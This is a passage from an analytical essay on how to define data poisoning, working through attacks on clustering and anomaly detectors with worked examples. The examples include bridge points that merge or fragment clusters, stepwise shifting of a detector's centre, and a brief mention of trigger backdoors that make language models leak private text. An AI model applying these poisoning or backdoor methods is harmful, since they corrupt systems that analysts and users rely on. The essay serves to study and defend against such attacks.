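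The goal-based definition is more convincing if it is loosened so that poisoning means tampering with the data a system learns from in order to violate any of its security goals. It then covers Kloft and Laskov's attack, obfuscation, backdoors and the 2012 attack. Its drawback is that only the tampering distinguishes poisoning from evasion, because evasion can also violate a security goal. A spammer who misspells telltale words, for example, violates integrity without poisoning anything.

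### A replacement or a copy

The 2013 framework by Biggio, Pillai and colleagues defines poisoning by analogy with attacks on supervised learning, so it can look like the error-based definition with a new measure. The reference clustering replaces the correct labels, the distance replaces the error rate, and the samples in D replace the test set.

The poisoning formula also inherits a weakness from the error-based definition it copies, whose narrow form misses backdoors. The formula measures only the overall change in the clustering, so an attack that moves a single important sample gets a score near zero.

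This criticism applies to the poisoning formula but not to the whole framework, which leaves the goal function g open. Obfuscation uses a different goal function, one that rewards the attacker for changing as little as possible outside the chosen samples. The framework also allows the clustering to be a division into separate groups, a set of overlapping groups or a hierarchy.

Cinà, Torcinovich and Pelillo (2020) use this freedom in *A black-box adversarial attack for poisoning clustering*. They keep the aim of poisoning set out in 2013 but accept any measure of similarity between clusterings. Their attacker alters existing samples without knowing the algorithm, and the attack's objective penalises the number and size of the changes. For Kloft and Laskov's detector, g could be how far the attacker has moved the centre of the accepted region towards the malicious input. Both attacks can be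 scored without a labelled test set.

Because the goal function can be anything, including classification error, the framework covers error-based poisoning as a special case. This generality is an advantage when describing attacks, but as a definition the framework rules nothing out until someone specifies what the system is supposed to protect or provide. Specifying this is easy for a spam filter and fairly easy for malware clustering, where analysts want to recognise families. It is much harder when an analyst clusters a dataset to see what is in it, because there may be no agreed purpose against which to judge the damage.

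## The case for defining poisoning by control of the training data

The control-based definition counts any malicious control of training data as poisoning, whatever the attacker's aim. To apply it, an analyst needs to find out little more than whether someone tampered with the data, which is possible even when nobody agrees on what a clustering is for.

### Definitions that name only the means

In their taxonomy for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Vassilev and colleagues define poisoning broadly as "adversarial attacks during the training stage", which includes attacks that alter the model's parameters or the training code. The control-based definition corresponds to their narrower term, data poisoning, in which the attacker controls part of the training data by inserting or modifying samples. They consider data poisoning possible in every type of learning they list,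 including unsupervised and reinforcement learning.

Neither definition mentions the attacker's aim. The taxonomy separates the attacker's objectives (integrity, availability and privacy violations) from capabilities such as control of training data, control of test data, or query access to a finished model. This separation is useful because one capability can serve several objectives. For generative systems, the taxonomy lists backdoor poisoning under privacy as well as integrity. For example, a backdoor can make a language model reveal private text whenever its input contains a trigger, without any misclassification.

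Misclassification comes back to some extent when Vassilev and colleagues describe the types of poisoning:

| Type | General description | Where classification comes back |
|---|---|---|
| Availability poisoning | Degrades the whole model, on all samples | Defenders can usually detect it through accuracy, precision and similar "classifier metrics" |
| Targeted poisoning | Changes the prediction on a small number of samples | In the simplest version, the model learns a wrong label |
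| Backdoor poisoning | Makes the model perform a behaviour of the attacker's choice when an input contains the trigger | The main text says that the model misclassifies such inputs |

The glossary's general descriptions of targeted and backdoor poisoning do not require classes, but they assume that the model later receives new inputs, so they do not cover clustering a fixed dataset. The narrower language is probably there because Vassilev and colleagues based the types of poisoning on the framework of Cinà and colleagues, whose survey was mostly about image classifiers.

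The taxonomy also sorts attacks less reliably by aim than by means. In one of its examples of availability poisoning, a detector watches for attacks on an industrial plant and regularly retrains on new data. The attacker imitates the signals of corrupted sensors during retraining so that the detector later misses real attacks. This looks like an integrity violation, since the detector is still running but lets attacks through. The taxonomy also puts poisoning of centroid-based anomaly detectors under availability, although Kloft and Laskov classed their attack on such a detector as an integrity violation. In both cases the means are clear, because the attacker controlled training data.

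Other researchers also start from the attacker's control of the training data, then add an aim. Muñoz-González and colleagues assume an attacker who controls a fraction of the training data and wants either to subvert the whole learning process or to make later evasion easier. In *Poisoning the Unlabeled Dataset of Semi-Supervised Learning*, Nicholas Carlini gives a broader aim, in which the attacker modifies or inserts training examples "in order to cause some potential harm", and counts attacks on clustering as poisoning. But the paper's introduction describes poisoning as making a model misclassify chosen examples, which is what Carlini's own attack does. The paper also describes the attacks on clustering as reducing the model's accuracy, although accuracy has no obvious meaning for data without labels.

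The European Union's AI Act comes closest to a pure definition by means. The European Commission's *Article 15* page gives the Act's rules on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity for high-risk AI systems, and paragraph 5 calls for measures against "attacks trying to manipulate the training data set (data poisoning)". The same sentence describes adversarial examples, the altered inputs used in evasion, as "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake". The Act therefore defines evasion by the error the attacker wants, but poisoning only by what the attacker manipulates. The word "trying" means that failed attempts count too. Paragraph 5 does imply a loose aim, because it opens by requiring systems to resist unauthorised third parties who try to alter their "use, outputs or performance", but an altered clustering fits that description as well as a wrong label does.

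A draft European standard on AI cybersecurity, *prEN 18282*, repeats this wording almost unchanged. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system, but did not change Article 15.

### Steering a learner to a chosen model

It is possible to leave the aim open and still be mathematically precise. Mei and Zhu (2015), in *Using Machine Teaching to Identify Optimal Training-Set Attacks on Machine Learners*, did this with an idea from education. In machine teaching, a teacher knows how a student learns, has a lesson in mind, and looks for the set of examples that will best teach it. Mei and Zhu replaced the teacher with an attacker and the student with a learning algorithm. In slightly simplified notation, the attacker wants to

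minimise R(θ_D) + E(D, D₀) over all permitted datasets D

subject to: θ_D is the model that the victim's algorithm learns from D

D₀ is the original training data and D is the data after tampering. The attacker's risk, R, measures how far θ_D, the model learned from D, is from what the attacker wants. If the attacker wants a particular model θ\*, R can be the distance between θ_D and θ\*. The attacker's effort, E, measures how much the data has changed, since large changes are easier to notice. A hard limit, such as at most B altered samples, can also restrict the set of permitted datasets.

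This is a two-level problem, like the 2012 attack on support vector machines, but it doesn't need a validation set with correct labels because the attacker compares the learned model with another model. To solve the problem, Mei and Zhu assumed that the attacker knows the learning algorithm, and they considered only algorithms whose training has a well-behaved mathematical solution. They could then calculate how a small change to the data would change the model, and adjust the data step by step.

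One experiment used 1,600 wines, each described by 11 measurements and labelled as better or worse. The fictional attacker wanted it to look as if only alcohol content affected quality. To get a target model, the researchers relabelled the wines by alcohol content alone and trained a classifier on the new labels. The attack then altered the original measurements, mainly alcohol, until a classifier trained on the real labels matched the target. This took an effort of 370, compared with 515 for a simpler attack that moved each wine separately until it fitted the target. The altered classifier would presumably misjudge some wines, but the attacker's formula doesn't count those errors.

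Another experiment had no classes. Its data recorded how many days Lake Mendota in Wisconsin was frozen each year from 1900 to 2000. A straight line fitted to these 101 numbers falls by about 0.1 days a year, which indicates warming. The attacker wanted to hide this trend by making the slope zero or positive.

The easiest way to produce a chosen slope depends on how the attacker measures effort. If effort is the sum of the squared changes, the best attack spreads small changes over the whole century. To get a slope of −0.1, it subtracts five days from the count for 1900, adds five to the count for 2000, and changes the counts in between by smaller amounts toward 1950. If effort is the sum of the absolute changes, the best attack changes only one year's count, but by about 170 days, which anyone who looked at the data would notice. In both cases the harm is in the fitted line, so the attack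 works even if nobody applies the line to test data.

All the learners in that paper were supervised, since every training example came with an answer, even if the answer was a number of days. Mei and Zhu (2015), in *The Security of Latent Dirichlet Allocation*, applied the same approach to an unsupervised method. Latent Dirichlet allocation finds topics in a collection of documents from words that tend to occur together. The attacker changes the documents as little as possible to make the algorithm produce the topics that the attacker wants its user to see. The attacker can judge success by whether those topics appear, even though there is no list of correct topics.

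*Some Submodular Data-Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learners* (Mei and Zhu, 2015), a technical report from the same year, describes the result of poisoning as a "wrong" model that is useful to the attacker. The quotation marks are in the original, and they suit a definition in which the model only has to serve the attacker. Machine teaching still uses a goal, and R plays much the same role as the goal function g in the 2013 framework for clustering. However, R can express any preference about the model, whether or not it corresponds to a recognised security violation.

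### Measuring damage without a goal

Robust statistics, the study of how well estimates withstand bad data, does not refer to an attacker's goal. In a contamination model, each sample comes from the process under study with probability 1 − ε and from another source with probability ε. This other source can be anything, including a broken instrument or an attacker. The damage is the amount by which the contaminated samples change the estimate.

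A standard measure is the breakdown point, the smallest share of bad data that can push an estimate arbitrarily far. Coretto and Hennig (2013), in *Consistency, breakdown robustness, and algorithms for robust improper maximum likelihood clustering*, define it for added data as r/(n + r), where n is the size of the original dataset and r is the smallest number of added points that can make the estimate break down.

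Take the numbers 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, and suppose an attacker adds copies of 1,000:

| Copies added | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | 170 | 4.5 |
| 4 | 447 | 6 |
| 5 | 502 | 503 |

An attacker can move the mean as far as they like by adding one large enough number. The mean's breakdown point is therefore 1/(5 + 1), or one sixth, the lowest possible for five numbers. The median stays between 2 and 6 until the attacker has added five numbers, so its breakdown point is 5/(5 + 5), or one half.

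The breakdown point is harder to interpret for clustering. In *Some issues in robust clustering*, Hennig (2023) considers a dataset with several clear clusters and a standard algorithm that must return a fixed number of them. If someone adds a single point far enough away, the algorithm gives that point its own cluster and merges two of the original ones. Whoever adds the point can therefore move that cluster's centre any distance, so the estimate has broken down in the technical sense. Hennig doubts that the result is useless, particularly if the merged clusters were close together. Hennig (2004) had noted in *Breakdown points for maximum likelihood estimators of location-scale mixtures* that the estimated parameters can break down without the grouping doing so, and vice versa.

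Hennig (2008), in *Dissolution point and isolation robustness*, therefore measures damage to the grouping itself, one cluster at a time:

1. Run the algorithm on the original data and pick a cluster, C.
2. Add some points and run the algorithm again.
3. Ignoring the added points, find the new cluster, D, that is most similar to C. Similarity is the number of samples in both C and D, divided by the number in at least one of them.
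4. If the similarity is one half or less, C has dissolved.

The dissolution point of C is the smallest share of added points that can make it dissolve. Suppose added points merge a cluster of ten samples with a cluster of four. The larger cluster survives because its similarity is 10/14, or about 0.71, while the smaller one dissolves because its similarity is 4/14, or about 0.29. If the clusters are malware families, an analyst tracking the smaller family loses it, while one tracking the larger family gets four samples that don't belong.

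The 2008 paper also introduces isolation robustness, which concerns whether a given number of added points can join clusters that are arbitrarily far apart. An attacker who uses bridge points is trying to join clusters in this way. Assessing isolation robustness requires neither correct labels nor knowledge of the attacker's goal.

### One definition for every system and aim

The control-based definition gives "poisoning" the same meaning for the wine classifier, the lake's trend line, the list of topics and the malware families. The error-based definition fits only the wine classifier well. The goal-based definition can cover all four, but only after someone has decided what each system is for.

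The control-based definition also covers attacks with new aims. Researchers who defined poisoning by misclassification had to make an exception for sponge poisoning, which only slows a model down, but the control-based definition already covered it. This matters especially for legislation, because the AI Act's drafters had to write rules for attackers who will be active in 2028 and later, possibly with aims nobody has thought of yet.

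The definition also fits the defenses available before training, when defenders may have suspicious data but not know what the attacker wants. For targeted poisoning, which is especially hard to defend against, Vassilev and colleagues suggest restricting access to the training data, recording where it came from, and verifying that nobody has altered it, none of which depends on the attacker's aim.

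### When has an attack succeeded?

Under this definition, someone who adds a thousand documents that have no effect on the model has poisoned it, just like someone who ruins it. That is reasonable in a law meant to stop attempts, but a researcher who wants to compare two attacks or test a defence needs to know how well each attack worked.

Robust statistics offers a general measure, the change in the estimate, but the size of a change is a poor measure of harm. In the example above, four added numbers raised the median from 4 to 6 without causing breakdown. If a company used the median to set a price, an attacker who wanted the price 50% higher would have succeeded. A large change can also be an improvement. A distant group of points may be a real cluster that the original data lacked, and Hennig knows of no formal definition that separates a group of outliers from a legitimate cluster. Coretto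 and Hennig point out that very small clusters can't be robust for this reason, since a group of outliers could just as legitimately be considered a cluster. A malware analyst could resist many attacks by ignoring every small, distant group, but would then miss new malware families.

Defenders of the control-based definition can reply that success can be specified separately for each system. Mei and Zhu do this by choosing R, and an analyst could do it by naming the malware families that must not dissolve. The AI Act also separates the definition of poisoning from the measurement of performance. Article 15(5) defines data poisoning, while Article 15(2) tells the Commission to encourage benchmarks for measuring accuracy, robustness and other aspects of performance. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a legal analysis, concludes that the Act's robustness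 and cybersecurity rules require resilience against disruptions of performance. Someone will therefore have to decide what performance means for each kind of system.

The reply is good because people can agree that someone tampered with a dataset long before they agree on the damage. But it leaves the hardest work to whoever writes the specification. If the system has no labels, that person faces the same questions as someone applying the goal-based definition, and may fall back on accuracy, as Vassilev and colleagues do in their advice on detecting availability attacks.

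### Bad data without an attacker

The other main objection is that the definition is too broad. Without the word "malicious," it also covers ordinary bad data. A faulty sensor or a careless typist can contaminate a dataset as thoroughly as an attacker can, and the contamination model covers all three. Hennig notes that outliers can be errors, irrelevant noise, signs of a real but unobserved condition, or valid members of a widely spread cluster. The data alone often can't show which of these an outlier is, or whether someone planted it. Machine teaching doesn't distinguish malice from good intent either, since a well-meaning teacher who picks examples for a student solves the same equation as an attacker.

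Official texts separate poisoning from accidental failures by requiring an attacker. Vassilev and colleagues exclude design and implementation flaws that cause failures without an adversary. Paragraph 4 of Article 15 of the AI Act covers errors and faults, including feedback loops in which a system's biased outputs affect the data it later learns from. Such loops can do as much damage as poisoning, but they are unintended. The Act covers attacks separately, in paragraph 5.

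Requiring malice solves the problem of faulty sensors, but it partly specifies the attacker's aim, which the definition was supposed to leave open. The definition also relies heavily on this requirement, because control by itself excludes almost nobody. Anyone who publishes a web page may be supplying training data for a language model. Suppose a company publishes hundreds of flattering pages about its own product in the hope that language models will repeat the praise. Like Mei and Zhu's attacker, it has inserted training data to change a model for its own benefit. Whether this is poisoning or only marketing depends on whether the company is acting maliciously, which is hard to decide without considering what harm it intends, and to whom.

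## Whether a clustering can be damaged without correct labels or a test phase

An analyst who clusters a fixed set of malware samples has neither correct labels nor a finished model to test, so this is where the error-based definition is most likely to fail. An attacker can still do the analyst a lot of harm, as an example with just six numbers can show.

### A bridge between two clusters

Single-linkage clustering starts with each sample in its own cluster and repeatedly joins the two closest clusters, measuring the distance between clusters by their nearest members. It stops when no two clusters are within a cut-off distance. With a cut-off of 3, the numbers 0, 1, 2, 6, 7 and 8 form two clusters, {0, 1, 2} and {6, 7, 8}, which stay separate because the gap between 2 and 6 is 4.

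Now an attacker adds the number 4. It lies 2 away from each cluster, so the algorithm joins all seven numbers into one cluster. This bridge point doesn't look like an outlier because it lies well inside the range of the data, and the attacker hasn't changed any of the original numbers. Joining clusters that are further apart takes more bridge points. To cross a gap of 8, the attacker needs two, because a single point in the middle would leave a gap of 4 on each side.

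The distance between clusterings that Biggio and colleagues used in 2013 puts a number on this damage. It starts from a table with one row and one column for each original sample. An entry is 1 if the row's sample and the column's sample share a cluster, and 0 if they don't. Before the attack, the table for the six numbers has a block of nine 1s for each cluster and 0s everywhere else. After the attack all 36 entries are 1, so 18 entries have changed. The distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes:

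d(Y, Y′) = ‖YYᵀ − Y′Y′ᵀ‖ = √18 ≈ 4.24

Y is a matrix with a row for each sample and a column for each cluster, with a 1 marking each sample's cluster. Multiplying Y by its transpose gives the table of shared clusters. Y′ is the same matrix after the attack, without a row for the attack point. The 18 changed entries represent nine pairs of numbers, such as 0 and 6, with each pair counted twice. The attack put the two numbers in each pair into the same cluster.

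This distance gives far more weight to large clusters than to small ones. Merging two clusters of 100 samples each puts 10,000 new pairs in the same cluster, while merging two clusters of five adds only 25. An attack that merges two small malware families would add very little to the distance compared with one that merges two large ones.

Suppose the analyst runs the program twice with no attack, and the second run swaps the names of clusters A and B. All six labels change, which would be an error rate of 100%. But the same numbers are still grouped together, so the table of shared clusters is identical and the distance is 0. After the real attack, only three labels change if the merged cluster keeps the name A. Counting changed labels therefore makes a harmless renaming look twice as bad as the attack that merged the two clusters.

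Counting errors in a clustering requires first deciding which cluster corresponds to which class. More than one rule for this is reasonable, and the choice of rule can determine whether an attack seems to have done any damage.

### From bridges to fragments

The analyst in the example can undo the damage by lowering the cut-off to 1.5, which leaves the 4 on its own and restores the original clusters. In their experiments on single-linkage clustering, Biggio and colleagues gave the algorithm an ideal version of this defence. After adding each attack point, they let it use whichever number of clusters, within a fixed range, brought the result closest to the reference clustering. A real analyst couldn't do this without knowing the reference clustering, so the experiments probably understate the damage.

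Lowering the cut-off stops working if the attacker adds 3 and 5 as well as 4, because every number from 0 to 8 is then 1 away from its neighbours. A cut-off of 1 or more joins everything, and a lower one leaves every number on its own. Joining everything changes 18 entries in the table, as before, but isolating the six original numbers changes only 12, for a distance of about 3.46. An algorithm that stays as close as possible to the reference clustering therefore isolates every number.

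The results on real data were similar. In these experiments, the attacker adds one point at a time. The algorithm cuts k − 1 links to form k clusters, and the attacker considers only the midpoint of each cut link. The most thorough version of the attack reruns the clustering for every candidate and keeps the point that does the most damage. Two faster versions, "hard" and "soft", estimate the damage by assuming that the point will merge the clusters on either side. The soft version also raises its estimate for points that start a bridge needing more than one point.

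The researchers tried the attacks on three datasets, with five runs on each. The first was a set of artificial points arranged in banana shapes. The second contained malware collected in March 2010, described by six features of its web traffic, such as the number of requests and the average length of the addresses. The third contained 330 MNIST images of each of the digits 0, 1 and 6. The last two rows of the table give results for the hard and soft versions.

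| | Banana-shaped data | Malware | Digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original samples in each run | 80 | 475 | 990 |
| Most attack points allowed | 20 (20% of the data) | 25 (5%) | 10 (1%) |
| Clusters before the attack | 4 | About 9 | 3 |
| Clusters after the attack | About 7 to 14 | About 20 to 25 | 100, the most allowed |
| Split | 3.75 to 3.85 | 2.41 to 2.76 | About 34 |
| Merge | About 1.2 | About 1.1 | 1.02 |

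Split is the number of final clusters that contain samples from one original cluster. Merge is the number of original clusters that have samples in one final cluster. Both equal 1 if the attack has no effect. In the example, the single bridge point gives a Split of 1 and a Merge of 2, while the three attack points give a Split of 3 and a Merge of 1. The paper's formulas take the largest value over all clusters, but the reported figures must be averages. On the digits, a Split of 34 over 3 original clusters gives 102 overlaps between original and final clusters, and a Merge of 1.02 over 100 final clusters gives the same total.

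The digits were by far the most fragile. The number of clusters reached its limit of 100 when the attacker controlled only 0.2% of the data, about two images. These images looked like mixtures of the digits they were meant to connect, such as 0 and 6. Random images had no effect, because the algorithm put each one in its own cluster and left the rest of the data unchanged. Random points also failed against the malware clusters, even though each one increased the number of clusters, so a rising number of clusters is not a reliable sign of damage.

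The Merge figure for the digits is very low. With 102 overlaps for 100 clusters, only one or two clusters can contain more than one digit, and Biggio and colleagues describe the final clusters as almost pure. If someone who knew the true digits labeled each cluster with its most common digit and counted the mislabeled images, they would probably find few errors, even though the three original clusters had broken apart.

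This is an inference, since the researchers report no error rate. It would be wrong if a mixed cluster held a large share of the images, because Split and Merge count clusters regardless of size. But it fits the researchers' conclusion that the attack failed to merge different digits. In the example with three attack points, the error rate is certainly zero, because each of the six original numbers has a cluster to itself and so none can be under the wrong name.

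Pure fragments do harm because the analyst can't put them back together without knowing which ones belong together, which is what the clustering was for. Someone who writes one malware signature for each cluster would write dozens for the same family, and would have no reason to suspect that it was one family.

### Hiding 3s among 6s

The obfuscation experiment in the 2013 paper comes closer to ordinary misclassification. The researchers added 100 images of the digit 3 to the 0s, 1s and 6s, and the algorithm at first put the 3s in their own cluster. The researchers then moved each 3 in a straight line towards the most similar 6, up to a maximum distance. Each image had 784 pixels with values from 0 to 1, so two images could be at most 28 apart.

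With a maximum of about 3 to 4, the algorithm returned three clusters and put the 3s with the 6s, almost exactly as the attacker wanted. The altered images still looked much like 3s, so anyone who saw them grouped with 6s would naturally say the algorithm had misclassified them. The researchers instead scored the attack by the distance between clusterings, but here the two descriptions largely agree.

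When the attacker changed the images by a distance of more than 4, the algorithm began to separate some of the 3s from the 6s again. The researchers attribute this to altered 3s that, at shorter distances, had connected the other 3s to the 6s. Once those images moved further towards the 6s, they no longer did so. A classifier with a fixed boundary would not normally behave this way, because an image that has crossed the boundary usually stays on the wrong side as it moves further in. In a clustering, the group a 3 ends up in depends on where all the other images are.

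The researchers concluded that a smarter attacker might alter only a few 3s and cause the rest to be grouped with the 6s, but they left this for later work. If this worked, most of the "misclassified" images would be unaltered.

### Scores that use class labels

Researchers who attack clusterings often have class labels, because they borrow their data from research on classification. They also have scores, such as the adjusted Rand index, that fall when a class is split into several pure clusters. This index measures how often two clusterings agree on whether a pair of samples belongs together, corrected for the agreement expected by chance. It is 1 for identical clusterings and around 0 for unrelated ones. Splitting a class lowers it because the split separates pairs that belong together.

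In their 2014 study of malware, Biggio and colleagues used another such score, the F-measure, which is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Precision is the share of samples that belong to the most common family in their cluster. Recall is the share of samples that lie in the cluster holding the most members of their family. When families are split across many small clusters, precision can be perfect, but recall is poor.

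These scores can be compared on the six numbers, taking 0, 1, 2 as one true class and 6, 7, 8 as the other:

| Measure | All six in one cluster | Each number on its own |
|---|---|---|
| Errors, naming each cluster after its most common class | 3 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Errors, matching each class to a single cluster | 3 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| 2013 distance (higher is worse) | 4.24 | 3.46 |
| F-measure (lower is worse) | 0.67 | 0.50 |
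| Adjusted Rand index (lower is worse) | 0 | 0 |

One rule for counting errors gives the fragments a perfect score, and another gives them a terrible one. The merger scores worse under the 2013 distance, the fragments score worse under the F-measure, and both score as total failures under the adjusted Rand index. Even with labels, which result is more harmful depends on what the analyst needs. A merger would hide a new malware family from someone looking for one, while fragments would badly mislead someone estimating how many families are active.

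The adjusted Rand index also weakens the case for the error-based definition because it uses only which samples belong together, not the names of the classes. Researchers can therefore compute it between the clusterings before and after an attack, without any labels. Those who switch to it to penalise splitting have already stopped counting misclassifications.

In the 2014 malware study, an attack worked about equally well with and without labels. The researchers attacked Malheur, an open-source tool for clustering malware by behaviour, and took the true families from the names that Kaspersky's antivirus scanner gave each sample. One version of the attack chose the bridge points that most lowered the F-measure, which required these names. Another needed no labels and chose the bridge points that most increased the 2013 distance. On data from the makers of Malheur, both versions reduced about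 40 clusters to 5 when the attacker added 2% to the data, and to one at 5%.

The attacks did less damage to a smaller collection of five malware families from 2013, where the attacker eventually ran out of useful bridge points. To keep the malware working, the attacker could only add actions to a sample's behaviour, and this often left the new sample too far from both clusters it was meant to connect. The researchers suggest that the dataset's smaller number of features may have limited the attacker.

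A victim will often have fewer labels than the researchers did. An antivirus scanner can name known malware families, but analysts use clustering partly to find new ones. A company could still use labels from old malware to choose the cut-off distance, as the researchers did in the 2014 study with Kaspersky's names for half of the samples. It could then estimate the F-measure on known families, but that estimate might not reveal an attack on a new family.

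The reference clustering may itself be poor, even before an attack. Villani, Lazzaro and colleagues (2026), in *Sonic*, tested HDBSCAN\*, an algorithm that looks for dense regions and leaves stray samples unassigned as "noise". They compared its clusterings of untampered data with the true classes using adjusted mutual information, which is 1 when two groupings are identical and 0 when they share no information. HDBSCAN\* scored 1.00 on pictures of dresses and ankle boots and 0.96 on two handwritten digits, but only 0.81 on messages from four newsgroups and 0.77 on photographs of cars and frogs. These figures are favourable because the researchers had tuned the algorithm and, for the pictures, picked pairs of classes that it separated well.

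If the reference clustering scores only 0.77, an attack could in principle move the result closer to the true classes, and this would still count as damage under the 2013 distance. An advantage of having true labels is that they would distinguish such an improvement from damage.

The victim doesn't have the reference clustering either, because computing it requires the data without the attack points. Researchers have it only because they added the attack points themselves. But the reference clustering is well defined, whereas correct labels may not exist. For example, there may be no fact about whether two pieces of malware that share half their code belong to the same family.

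### The missing test phase

The number 4 also shows what difference a test phase makes. Suppose the analyst has found the two clusters, keeps them fixed, and assigns each new number to the nearest one. The 4 is then harmless, because it joins one of the clusters, depending on how the program breaks ties, and the other six numbers stay where they were. It becomes an attack point if the analyst instead adds it to the data and runs the clustering again, which destroys both clusters.

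Some clustering systems have a test phase. Malheur can assign new malware to clusters it found earlier if the sample is close enough to one of them. The neural networks in *Hidden Backdoor Attack on Deep Contrastive Clustering* also have a test phase, and those with a backdoor still had 88% to 89% accuracy on clean test images. The error-based definition can apply to such systems if someone has labels for the test data, but it can't apply when an analyst clusters a dataset once and reads the result.

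Treating the analyst's original samples as the test data could make the definition cover clustering, but it would erase the difference between poisoning and evasion, because the same samples would be both training and test data. The spill-over attack by Chhabra and colleagues, in which altering one sample moves others to a new cluster, shows this problem.

Their proof that spill-over can happen in k-means, an algorithm that assigns each sample to the cluster with the nearest average, relies on how those averages move. Suppose a cluster of ten numbers averages 40 and the neighbouring cluster averages 100, so the boundary between them is at 70. The attacker changes a number in the first cluster from 69 to 100. It joins the second cluster without altering that cluster's average, but the nine numbers left behind now average about 36.8. The boundary moves down to about 68.4, so a number at 68.5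 switches clusters even though the attacker did not alter it.

This looks like evasion for the altered number, since the attacker changed an input and the algorithm put it in a different group. It looks like poisoning for the number at 68.5, because somebody else's data changed the result. The two effects could not happen together against a fixed classifier, because altering one test image does not affect the prediction for another.

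Chhabra and colleagues tested the attack on k-means and on Ward's method, which repeatedly joins the two clusters whose merger adds least to the spread within clusters. The attacker needed access to the data and a rough idea of how the victim measured distance, but didn't need to know which algorithm the victim used.

The black-box attack by Cinà and colleagues can alter many samples at once. Its genetic algorithm starts with a random set of changes, then repeatedly combines earlier sets, mutates the result and favours the sets with the lowest scores. The score is the adjusted mutual information between the clusterings before and after the changes, plus a penalty for large or numerous changes. In the experiments, the algorithm ran the victim's clustering 110 times. The researchers found no substantial difference when they measured similarity with the adjusted Rand index or the 2013 distance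 instead, and none of the three measures requires class labels.

To compare the two attacks, Cinà and colleagues restricted theirs to a single altered sample and ran it 20 times on each task. The table shows how many samples changed clusters when their attacker could alter each feature by at most half as much as in the spill-over attack. The k-means figures for the spill-over attack include the altered sample.

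| Data | Algorithm | Samples in the attacked cluster | Moved by spill-over attack | Moved by black-box attack (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small digit images, 4s towards 1s | Ward | 181 | 24 | 24 |
| Small digit images, 9s towards 8s | Ward | 164 | 21 | 21 |
| MNIST, 4s towards 1s | Ward | 192 | 11 | 9.1 |
| MNIST, 3s towards 2s | Ward | 176 | 2 | 12 |
| Hand postures | k-means | 209 | 5 | 5 |
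| Wheat kernels | k-means | 79 | 2 | 2 |

The results vary widely. One altered image moved about 13% of the cluster of small 4s, but in the wheat data the spill-over attack moved only one sample besides the altered one. The results for the small digit images are probably identical because Ward's method joins whole groups at a time, so a small change to one image can send an entire subgroup to the other cluster.

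The spill-over figures for digits also need some correction because, as Cinà and colleagues point out, several of the altered images contained pixel values too high for a real image. When they cut these values back to the permitted range, the number of small 4s that moved fell from 24 to 21, and the number of MNIST 4s from 11 to 9. The spill-over still occurred, so it did not depend on impossible images.

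Cinà and colleagues also found that their altered samples could make supervised classifiers, including neural networks, misclassify them. Data altered to disrupt a clustering can therefore also be used to evade a classifier. Whether the attack is poisoning or evasion depends on what the recipient does with the data, which the attacker may not know in advance.

Attacks like these are slow on large datasets because the attacker has to repeat the whole clustering for every set of changes. Most of the data stays the same, so Sonic, an attack by Villani and colleagues, processes the untouched samples once, saves the result, and then updates only the altered ones, using a faster algorithm that approximates HDBSCAN\*. With 1% of the samples altered, Sonic was on average 27 times faster than the earlier method on MNIST and 84 times faster on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and it did similar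 damage.

Sonic also uses adjusted mutual information, but HDBSCAN\* required one change. If an attack turns a whole cluster into noise, an ordinary score may treat all the noise as one cluster, so the samples would still appear to be grouped together. Villani and colleagues therefore gave each noise sample its own label before computing the score. This damage is hard to describe as misclassification, because the algorithm leaves the samples unassigned instead of putting them in a wrong class.

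In one test, apparently on MNIST, the attacker altered 1% of the samples by small amounts. Agreement between the clusterings before and after the attack fell to 0.15 for HDBSCAN\*. With the same altered samples, it fell to 0.04 for single linkage but stayed at 1.00 for complete linkage and Ward's method and at 0.99 for average linkage. When the attacker altered 10% of the samples by larger amounts, agreement fell to 0.00 for HDBSCAN\* and to 0.69 for complete linkage, Ward's method and average linkage.

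Single linkage is easy to attack because it measures the distance between two clusters using only their nearest members, so a few well-placed points can connect them. Complete linkage uses the farthest members. By that measure, the clusters 0, 1, 2 and 6, 7, 8 are 8 apart, and adding a 4 between them doesn't bring them closer. Biggio and colleagues expected in 2013 that methods based on averages would resist poisoning better, though not necessarily obfuscation, and the Sonic results partly support this.

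But the altered samples in that test were designed to disrupt HDBSCAN\*, and an attacker who knows that the victim uses complete linkage can design samples to disrupt that method instead. *Poisoning complete-linkage hierarchical clustering* (Biggio and Roli, 2014) presents such an attack and reports that it was effective on artificial data, malware and handwritten digits.

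## Whether a missed anomaly is a misclassification

Unlike one-off clustering, an anomaly detector has a test phase. After learning from past data, it marks each new input as normal or anomalous, and marking an attack as normal looks like an error. Kloft and Laskov describe poisoning this way, with an attacker who adds data so that a detector will "misclassify a given malicious point as benign". Their detector learns without labels, so this is the best evidence that the error-based definition can cover unsupervised learning.

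They also describe the aim without mentioning classes, as forcing the detector to accept an input outside the region it treats as normal. Their mathematics follows this description by tracking how far the attacker has moved the region. A misclassification occurs only once the region has moved far enough to include that input.

### Moving the centre

The detector takes the average of its training data as its centre, c, and flags any input further than a distance r from c. Because normal traffic changes over time, it also updates c after each input it accepts. Kloft and Laskov assume an attacker who knows how the detector works and where its centre is. This attacker can send new data but can't change or delete anyone else's.

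An attack point only works if the detector accepts it, so the best place for one is at the edge of the accepted region, on the line from the centre to the target input. Each accepted point moves the centre slightly towards the target. The edge moves with it, so the attacker can place the next point a little further out.

Suppose a detector monitors a single number. It has learned from ten readings with an average of 50, and it accepts anything within 10 of the average. An attacker wants it to accept 65. Each new reading replaces an old one that equals the current average, so an attack point at 60 moves the average to 51, and another at 61 moves it to 52. After five such points the average is 55, and the detector accepts 65.

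Kloft and Laskov measure the attacker's progress by the relative displacement:

D_i = (c_i − c_0)·a / r

Here c_0 is the centre before the attack, c_i is the centre after i attack points, and a is the unit vector from c_0 towards the target. Multiplying by a keeps only the movement in the target's direction. In the example, D is (55 − 50)/10, or 0.5. The attack succeeds when D equals the target's original distance from the edge of the region, measured in radii.

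The number of attack points needed depends on the detector's memory. With a fixed window of n samples, every attack point moves the centre by r/n, so D_i = i/n. If the detector keeps all its data, each attack point counts for less as the dataset grows, and the steps add up to at most

D_i ≤ ln(1 + i/n)

In the example, the attacker would need seven attack points instead of five. The difference becomes much larger for distant targets, as these figures for n = 1,000 show:

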